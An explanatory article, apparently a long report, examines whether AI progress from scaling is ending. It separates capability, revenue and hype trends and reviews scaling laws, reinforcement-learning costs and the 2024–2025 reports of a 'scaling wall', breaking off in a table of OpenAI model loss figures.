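# Is AI progress from scaling coming to an end? Capability, revenue and hype as separate trends

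## What is the exponential in AI, and what would its end be?

Since about 2020, AI models have improved mainly because developers trained them with rapidly growing amounts of computing power. People who follow the field often call this progress "the exponential", but they do not always say which quantity is growing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the term this way in February 2026, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that what had surprised him most in the previous three years was how few people recognised that "we are near the end of the exponential".

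### What Amodei meant

When Amodei said we are near "the end of the exponential", he meant that AI models are nearing the top of a progression in ability, which is almost the opposite of a stall. Just before, he had described the models' progress from a smart high-school student to a smart college student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, with programming already further along. Patel understood him this way, and asked why he thought the goal was one year away and not ten. SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* also took "end" to mean an endgame, in which AI systems reach the top score on every test that measures them against human ability. Out of context, the sentence sounds like a forecast of a stall, and AIToolly's *Dario Amodei Suggests 'Near the End of the Exponential' Era for AI* (2026), based on little more than the headline, took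 it to imply a deceleration.

Amodei's other statements fit this reading. He told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*, "We don't see anything slowing down." In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one or two more years of scaling would probably be enough to reach the goal. The curve has to keep rising for anyone to get there, so a stall before that point would count against him.

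Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines the goal, "powerful AI", as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This goes well beyond parity with human experts, and in the interview he said that it did not exist yet.

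Amodei put 90% on reaching the goal within ten years. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to outside shocks, such as turmoil inside several companies at once or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories there. The other half reflected his doubt about tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was only "almost certain" that models would get good enough at these, but had little doubt about tasks like programming, where a developer can check automatically whether the program works. He also had what he called a hunch, about 50/50, that the goal was one to two years away, or perhaps one to three.

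These numbers were not calculated, since the ten-year figure became "99%, 95%" later in the same conversation. The 50/50 is the judgement of a well-informed person whose company sells the product. His record lends it some support. In 2023 he told Patel to expect, within three years, systems that would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but he was dissatisfied because he had assumed that such a system would automate large parts of office work, and it had not.

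### Exponential and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its pace is usually given as a doubling time, the time it takes to double. A quantity that starts at x₀ and has a doubling time of T reaches x₀ · 2^(t/T) after time t. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then almost vertical. Analysts therefore prefer a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Exponential growth is a straight line on this chart, and the line bends if growth slows.

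No physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever. The usual alternative is the logistic, or S-shaped, curve, in which growth depends both on how much there is already and on how much room remains below a ceiling. The quantity x grows at the rate r · x · (1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, that term falls towards zero, and so does growth. The table shows two invented quantities that both start at 1 and initially grow at a pace of one doubling a year.

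| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | Growth of the S-curve over the previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | ×3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | ×3.6 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | ×2.8 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | ×1.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | ×1.3 |

After two years the curves differ by about 3%, too little for any existing measure of AI to detect. Between years 6 and 8 the S-curve gains 33 points, more than in any other two years of the table, even though its growth factor has by then fallen to less than half its starting value. Someone living through those years could correctly report the biggest advance so far.

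AI models' scores on a test with a maximum of 100% follow something like an S-curve however fast the models are improving, because the scores have to level off near the maximum. This flattening, caused by the test's upper limit, is called saturation. A technology can also advance through a series of S-curves, with a new method taking off as the old one levels out, and over a long period the series may look like one exponential.

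### What developers scale

Scaling means improving AI models by increasing the computing power, data and model size that go into training and running them. Amodei traces his own belief in it to a memo he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Clever methods matter little, on this view, beside a few plain ingredients: the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training objective that goes on working at any size. (The remaining two items on his list of seven concern numerical stability.)

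Training begins with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text or code. The variety of the training data matters as well as the amount. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained on a narrow set of literary texts, generalized poorly to other kinds of writing. Its successor, GPT-2, was trained on a wide scrape of the web and began to show general skill.

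Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as competition mathematics or programming, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Amodei said that Anthropic now saw the same regular gains from RL as from pretraining, across a wide variety of tasks. Patel had complained that RL had no publicly known scaling law (a fitted formula relating a model's results to what went into it). In response, Amodei could cite only Anthropic's internal experience, which outsiders could not check, and the mathematics contest results that other companies had published alongside their models.

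Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model. A developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it reason longer before it answers, but this uses much more compute. Developers have to divide their chips between training and inference. In Amodei's simplified picture of the industry, a company gives about half of its computing power to each.

He described the gains from training as "log-linear", meaning that the score rises by the same number of points each time the input is multiplied by a given factor. Suppose a score rises by five points whenever training compute triples. If compute grows exponentially, tripling every year, the score rises by five points a year, which is a straight line on an ordinary chart.

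Whether capability grows exponentially depends on the unit used to measure it. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that scaling laws predict an "exponential increase" in cognitive capabilities. This is consistent with log-linear scores only if capability is measured in a unit that multiplies by the same factor with each equal step in score. The length of task that a model can complete might be such a unit because, unlike a percentage on an exam, it can keep doubling.

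### Three curves with one name

Besides capability, people apply the word "exponential" to revenue and, more loosely, to rising public expectations. Amodei described one fast exponential in what the models can do and another, "downstream of that", in their diffusion through the economy. His evidence for the second was largely Anthropic's revenue, which he said had grown about tenfold a year. Revenue is a rough proxy for diffusion, because a company's revenue also depends on its prices and market share.

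Patel doubted this separation, suggesting that people use diffusion as an excuse when a model cannot do the job. Companies routinely hire people despite the great trouble and expense. An AI system that could replace an employee should be easier to take on, because it can read a firm's entire message history in minutes and the firm can copy an instance it has already vetted.

Amodei replied by citing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Individual developers and young startups adopt such a product many months before large companies, which have to put it through legal review, security checks and several layers of management. This is a good reply, because both kinds of customer buy the same model, so its capabilities cannot explain the gap. But the gap lasts only months, and it doesn't show whether management or the limits of current models are holding back the work that nobody has yet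 handed over to AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* summarises an interview in which Amodei, the company's president, allowed for a longer delay, because adoption in companies can stall for "human reasons" even if models keep improving.

Public expectation follows a different pattern from capability and revenue. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that every few months people either become convinced that AI is "hitting a wall" or get excited about some breakthrough, while the models' abilities rise smoothly. Glenn Lockwood, who quotes the passage on his website, comments that this makes scaling laws jagged up close and smooth from afar. He compares them with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which people have reinterpreted so that it still holds. The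 comparison matters because if people can switch to a new measure whenever the old one flattens, no observation could ever show that the exponential had ended.

### The possible ends

At least six events could count as the end of the exponential. Amodei meant the one in which AI reaches human level. Reaching that point need not change the shape of the curve, since models could keep improving at the same pace or faster. People may also disagree about whether it has happened, as Patel's disappointment over the 2023 forecast shows.

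Falling returns to inputs would be a real bend in the trend. Here, falling returns means that each tripling of compute adds fewer points than the previous tripling did. This is a stronger condition than each extra unit of compute adding less than the one before, which is already true when gains are log-linear. Falling returns in this stronger sense are the "wall" of the public debate. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the critic Gary Marcus with coining the slogan "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022.

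Progress could also slow because inputs grew more slowly, even if the scaling law still held exactly. Amodei estimated that the industry's computing power grows about threefold a year, but he expects even an economy with powerful AI to grow by perhaps 10–20% a year. "At some point you run out of money in the economy," he said. In the illustration above, if compute grew 20% a year instead of tripling, the annual gain would fall from five points to about 0.8, if nothing else improved.

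Developers might choose to slow down, and in September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they must, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. But calling for a slowdown does not guarantee one. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

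A revenue downturn would begin with customers buying less than AI companies had planned for. These companies order data centres a year or two ahead, so growing more slowly than forecast can ruin one of them. Amodei gave this risk as his reason for limiting Anthropic's orders. In a collapse of expectations, investors and the public would stop believing in the technology's promise, and share prices and funding would fall, but the models would work as well as before.

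Anthropic's position in September 2026 shows how one of these ends could come without the others. Amodei was asking for a slowdown, and he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically since about the summer. Karpf, a critic of the proposal, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. If every developer had done as Amodei asked, capability would have grown more slowly while scaling still worked, money and chips were available, sales were rising, expectations were high, and no model had yet met his definition of powerful AI.

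Share prices could also crash even as new models kept improving on trend, or sales could keep growing for years after the last better model, as slow-moving companies adopted existing ones. But the end of one trend can cause the end of another. Revenue and money from confident investors pay for the next round of computing power, so losing either would affect the supply of computing power a year or two later, once the data centres already under construction had opened. Capability might then improve more slowly even though scaling still worked.

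## How does more computing power make AI models better?

### Loss and the first scaling law

During pretraining, a model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. To calculate the loss, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, average these over the text, and drop the minus sign. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

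*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), by a team led from OpenAI that included Amodei, showed that this number falls predictably. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute. In a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor. The proportions of the model, such as depth relative to width, made very little difference.

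For compute, the law is L = (K/C)^0.05, where L is the loss, C is training compute and K is a fitted constant. It assumes that the developer has enough data and picks the best model size for each amount of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If training compute grew fivefold every year, this increase would take about 8.6 years. At threefold a year, it would take almost 13.

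Returns therefore diminish at every point on the curve. Going from one unit of compute to two cuts the loss by 3.4%, but going from ten units to eleven cuts it by only 0.5%. To get the same percentage improvement each year, a developer has to multiply compute by the same factor each time. Steady progress has always depended on exponentially growing inputs, even in the years when progress looked easiest. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes a "scaling paradox": scaling has been a huge success, but the laws that inspired it show "extremely poor returns to scale".

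### The Chinchilla formula

The 2020 law can't hold for ever, because under it the loss would eventually approach zero. No model could predict every word of a text it has never seen. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must flatten out at some point, but they saw no sign of it in their data. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula:

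L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which reflects how unpredictable text really is. They estimated it at 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size (A = 406.4, α = 0.34).
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text (B = 410.7, β = 0.28).

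Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed computing budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained over 400 models and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier experiments' fixed schedule for the size of training adjustments, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. The earlier experiments also used much smaller models.

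They then tested their advice against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and was cheaper to run because it was smaller.

But their published constants contained errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35, β = 0.37) give about 20. The table applies the unrounded corrected constants to Gopher, Chinchilla and two imaginary larger versions of Chinchilla.

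| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 10× Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |
| 1,000× Chinchilla's compute | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.86 |

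With a floor of 1.82, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss. Training can reduce only the part above the floor, which falls much faster than the total loss, by about a third for each tenfold increase in compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives an exponent of one-sixth for this part and finds that Chinchilla's data fit it. At that rate, halving the part above the floor takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute, or about two and a half years if compute grows fivefold a year. Each further halving takes another factor of 64, so compute still has to grow exponentially.

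Researchers are still revising the Chinchilla formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula, when fitted to small models, predicts a large model's loss less accurately as the gap in compute between them widens. One reason may be that the formula treats model size and data as independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. Their version raises the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power, k, and is the same as the Chinchilla formula when k is 1.

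On Meta's own training runs, this cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another group's runs the error only fell from 2.5% to 2.3%. At the scale of today's largest models, the best ratios of tokens to parameters under the two formulas differ by a factor of 100. None of the runs in the comparison came near that scale, so the new ratio is a long extrapolation. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula by counting repeated or synthetic text as a certain amount of fresh text, which matters if fresh text becomes scarce. In all these versions, the loss falls ever more slowly towards a floor.

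### From loss to ability

The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by just over 1%, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. Small differences in loss can matter this much because the loss is an average over every token. A fall of 0.026 per token makes a 1,000-token passage about 100 billion times more probable. Most tokens are also easy enough that even a weak model gets them right, so much of the remaining improvement has to come from the hard ones, such as the number after an equals sign, which a model can't predict reliably unless it can do the sum.

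Tasks with many steps magnify small improvements further. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Someone who saw only the final scores might think a new ability had appeared suddenly, although the model's accuracy on each step had improved gradually.

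This makes it hard to forecast particular abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from earlier work and found that only 18 (39%) scaled predictably. On the others, results got worse with scale, moved up and down, showed no trend or jumped abruptly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that the jumps are hard to predict because the smaller models all perform about the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled experiments, but that those trends frequently break down in realistic settings, where developers train their models in different ways.

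A model's loss is still informative about its ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities. So a developer can be fairly confident that a model trained with ten times the compute will be better, without knowing what it will be better at.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

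RL produces a score, such as the share of mathematics problems solved, so it needs a curve with a ceiling. The public scaling law for RL that Patel found lacking had in fact come out four months before his interview with Amodei. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on RL experiments and fitted an S-shaped curve:

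R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

Here R is the score after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the score before RL, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. The middle of the curve is almost straight when the score is plotted against the logarithm of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows that the slope is greatest in this middle part and shrinks near both ends. The "log-linear" gains that Amodei described may come from this part of the curve.

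Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and the second half followed it closely. This is good evidence, but the forecast covered only a doubling of computing power, which is a short distance on a logarithmic chart, and the model had only eight billion parameters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the training tasks and the subject of the test. The ceiling also depends on the method. In one of Khatri's experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

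It is less clear whether RL teaches a model new methods or makes it more likely to use ones it already had. Cheng and colleagues found that after RL, models were usually better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, especially in mathematics. This suggests that training had narrowed the range of methods they tried. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. If RL mainly makes better use of what a model learned in pretraining, then how far it can improve models will depend on further progress in pretraining. These experiments used short training runs on fairly small models, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

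Returns to inference compute follow a similar pattern. Reasoning models are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before they answer, and their scores typically rise log-linearly with the length of the reasoning.

### Ord's argument about cost

Ord thinks that both routes take much more compute than they seem to. In October 2025, he argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL gives particularly poor returns. He used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, a factor of 10,000. A later chart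 for o3, o1's successor, shows a similar trend, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute.

A plausible reason for this is that RL gives the model less to learn from. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. In RL, as *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains, it writes out a whole chain of reasoning before getting feedback on whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

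Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord estimates that a similar improvement through reinforcement learning (RL) alone would take about a million times more RL compute. His estimate is rougher than the pretraining figure because it combines his reading of the o1 charts with outside estimates of how inference compares with training.

Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning has helped mainly by making longer reasoning useful. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed it came from. He first estimated how much better the new model was when both used the same number of tokens, then attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

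| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning was up to 30 times longer, which made each answer up to 30 times more expensive. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for inference with every use. But these figures come from one pair of models from one company, and Ord acknowledges that the last row depends partly on his having drawn a straight line, though the true trend must bend.

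*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, agrees that RL gains come largely with longer reasoning, but doubts that the cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell about threefold in those eight months, even though GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the top of that range, a task that cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI concedes that tests may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them. New abilities are also still expensive when they first appear.

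Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A week's work takes more tokens than an hour's work, just as it takes a person more time, so the rising bill for longer tasks doesn't show that AI is getting more expensive relative to human labour. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 did not raise the cost of AI relative to human labour, although some achievements, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on much heavier spending. In a second analysis, Redwood Research compared the costs of AI and human labour on tasks from METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete, and concluded that Ord's method greatly overestimates the models' hourly cost.

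These replies weaken the case that inference costs will be a lasting burden, but they do less to answer Ord's argument about training. Epoch AI points out that he read the slopes off a few data points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods can make the slope steeper. Khatri's best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would shrink the 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one. So Ord's exact figure is uncertain, but each tenfold increase in RL compute still costs ten times as much as the last.

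### Why a growing share for RL gives a temporary boost

Scaling RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started from almost nothing. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount, an increase of about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

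The effect on progress can be large even if the scaling law doesn't change. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fivefold a year, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points to some score. The developer raises RL's share of the total from 1% to 50% over two years and then keeps it there.

| Year | RL's share of training compute | Growth in RL compute | Growth in pretraining compute | Points added by RL |
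|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | ×50 | ×4.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 10% to 50% | ×25 | ×2.8 | 21 |
| 3 | stays at 50% | ×5 | ×5 | 10 |

In the third year, RL adds only about half as many points as in the second, although spending grows just as fast. The model keeps its earlier gains and RL continues to add points at the pace that total compute allows, so progress slows but does not stop. Extending the trend from the first two years would overestimate the later gains.

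Ord wrote in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". His outlook is especially bleak because he believes pretraining scaling had already stalled. Amodei, however, told Patel that pretraining was still giving Anthropic gains. If Amodei is right, a developer that can no longer raise RL's share will still improve its models through both kinds of training, as long as it can get the chips, power, data and money to keep multiplying its total compute.

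## Were the earlier reports of a scaling wall right?

Like Ord, who believed pretraining had stalled, critics, journalists and some leading researchers have said since 2022 that scaling had hit a wall. Executives at AI companies have denied it. Outsiders could seldom check either claim, because developers rarely publish the loss of their best models. But in November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described how the loss of the company's models had changed since GPT-3.5. The loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then fell steeply in 2026.

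### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Deep learning, the method behind all the GPT models, trains large neural networks. Marcus argued that scaling laws, like Moore's law, were observations that might stop holding. He also argued that they described how well a model predicts words, which he did not regard as understanding. His evidence was that larger models wrote more fluently but were no more trustworthy. He wanted developers to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI programs.

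A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which had a much lower loss than GPT-3.5. Pachocki writes that GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, writing out its steps before answering, and that this led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. If Marcus meant his title as a forecast that larger models would soon stop improving, he was wrong. His complaint about trustworthiness still applies, since chatbots still make up facts. In April 2024 he claimed more narrowly that large language models were reaching diminishing returns. Seven months later, journalists reported much the same from inside the companies.

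### The reports of November 2024

The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI intended as GPT-4's successor, had fallen short of the company's hopes. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he expected it to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had tried Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better with language, perhaps no better at programming, and possibly more expensive to run. Employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Developers were filling the gap with text generated by existing models, and the new model came to resemble the old ones.

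Bloomberg reported similar problems at two competitors, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had delayed its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus. Then Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and now everyone was looking for the next thing. This was a serious concession from perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling. But he had since co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had far less money than its rivals and would benefit if ideas came to matter more than chips.

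Much of this testimony was about models falling short of people's hopes, which is a poor measure of returns to compute. GPT-4 used a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-3, so on a log-linear trend, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should bring only half as large an improvement. The reports did not give Orion's training compute, so readers could not tell whether it had fallen below the trend.

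Commercial reasons could also explain the missing large models. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that it "performed well", but that Anthropic kept it in-house to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prices make this plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, its older large model, and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that can pass on most of a large model's ability to a small one has little reason to sell the large one. Understanding AI also notes that small models were doing unusually well at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on several tests, and Google reported that its small Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro. But SemiAnalysis's account, like the press reports it disputed, depended on information that outsiders could not check.

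Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* describes how industry leaders argued about the reports at a conference in San Francisco that month. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data supplier Scale AI, said that the industry seemed to have "hit a wall on pre-training" but not on progress in AI. Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks said that cost alone made ever-larger models impractical, whether or not there was a wall. Amodei said that nothing he had seen led him to expect a slowdown. All three had a commercial interest in the question, and Wang's company earned its money from the specialised data that developers use after pretraining. Wang's description turned out to be the most accurate, at least for OpenAI. Amodei was speaking from experience at another company, so he may also have been right.

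In December 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, wrote an essay with a colleague called "Is AI progress slowing down?". They thought it was premature to declare scaling dead. They were struck by how quickly industry leaders had switched from promising larger models to promising longer reasoning, and concluded that insiders' forecasts deserved little deference. They expected longer reasoning to help most in fields like mathematics and programming, where answers are clearly right or wrong. They also argued that AI's economic effects would depend more on products and adoption than on further gains in ability. Their essay has needed less correction than anything else written about the wall that winter, partly because they declined to predict how far scaling would go.

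### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. The comparison weakened the case for simply building larger models. It was weaker evidence against the scaling law, because the law predicts a model's loss, and a smaller model can be better at programming if its developer has a better way to teach it after pretraining.

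GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Altman had said that talking to it was like consulting an expert with a doctorate in any subject, but many users saw only a modest improvement. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". People who believed in the wall saw this as the strongest evidence yet, because GPT-5 came more than two years after GPT-4 and had a full version number, which OpenAI had previously kept for its largest steps.

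But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling. Continuing the trend of hundredfold increases in pretraining compute would have taken about 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so GPT-5's results can't show that more compute has stopped helping.

OpenAI could hardly have kept to the old trend at that time. Leaked data suggest that it trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as powerful, so a run 100 times larger and equally long would need about 800,000 H100s. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Even the smaller target of 10^27 operations would have used about half its chips for three months, which You thought "would be pretty irresponsible".

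The same arithmetic applies to Orion, which OpenAI trained in 2024. If a hundredfold step over GPT-4 was out of reach at the start of 2025, Orion must have been a much smaller step. The scaling law would therefore have predicted a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Another reason for OpenAI to hold back on larger pretraining runs was that RL and longer reasoning were producing more improvement per dollar. Transformer reported in October 2025 that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had the chips. A hundredfold increase every two years would require ten times as much compute each year, which Epoch's Josh You considered unrealistic. The same increase every three years, or about fivefold a year, might be feasible.

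In "On the Slow Death of Scaling", the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a broader case against size. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 beats BLOOM despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found the same trend systematically across two years of submissions to a public ranking of open models.

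These comparisons show that methods matter a lot and that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability. They are weaker evidence about compute, because a small model can make up for its size by training on more text, as Chinchilla did against Gopher. The winning models are also newer, and if the methods that improved them work in large models too, a developer with more compute can use them to build a better model. Hooker's examples would be evidence against scaling only if larger models lost their advantage when large and small models alike used the best current methods.

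### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as part of a proposal that developers measure their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor AI systems better. The table's third column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

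| Model | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | about 2.5 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

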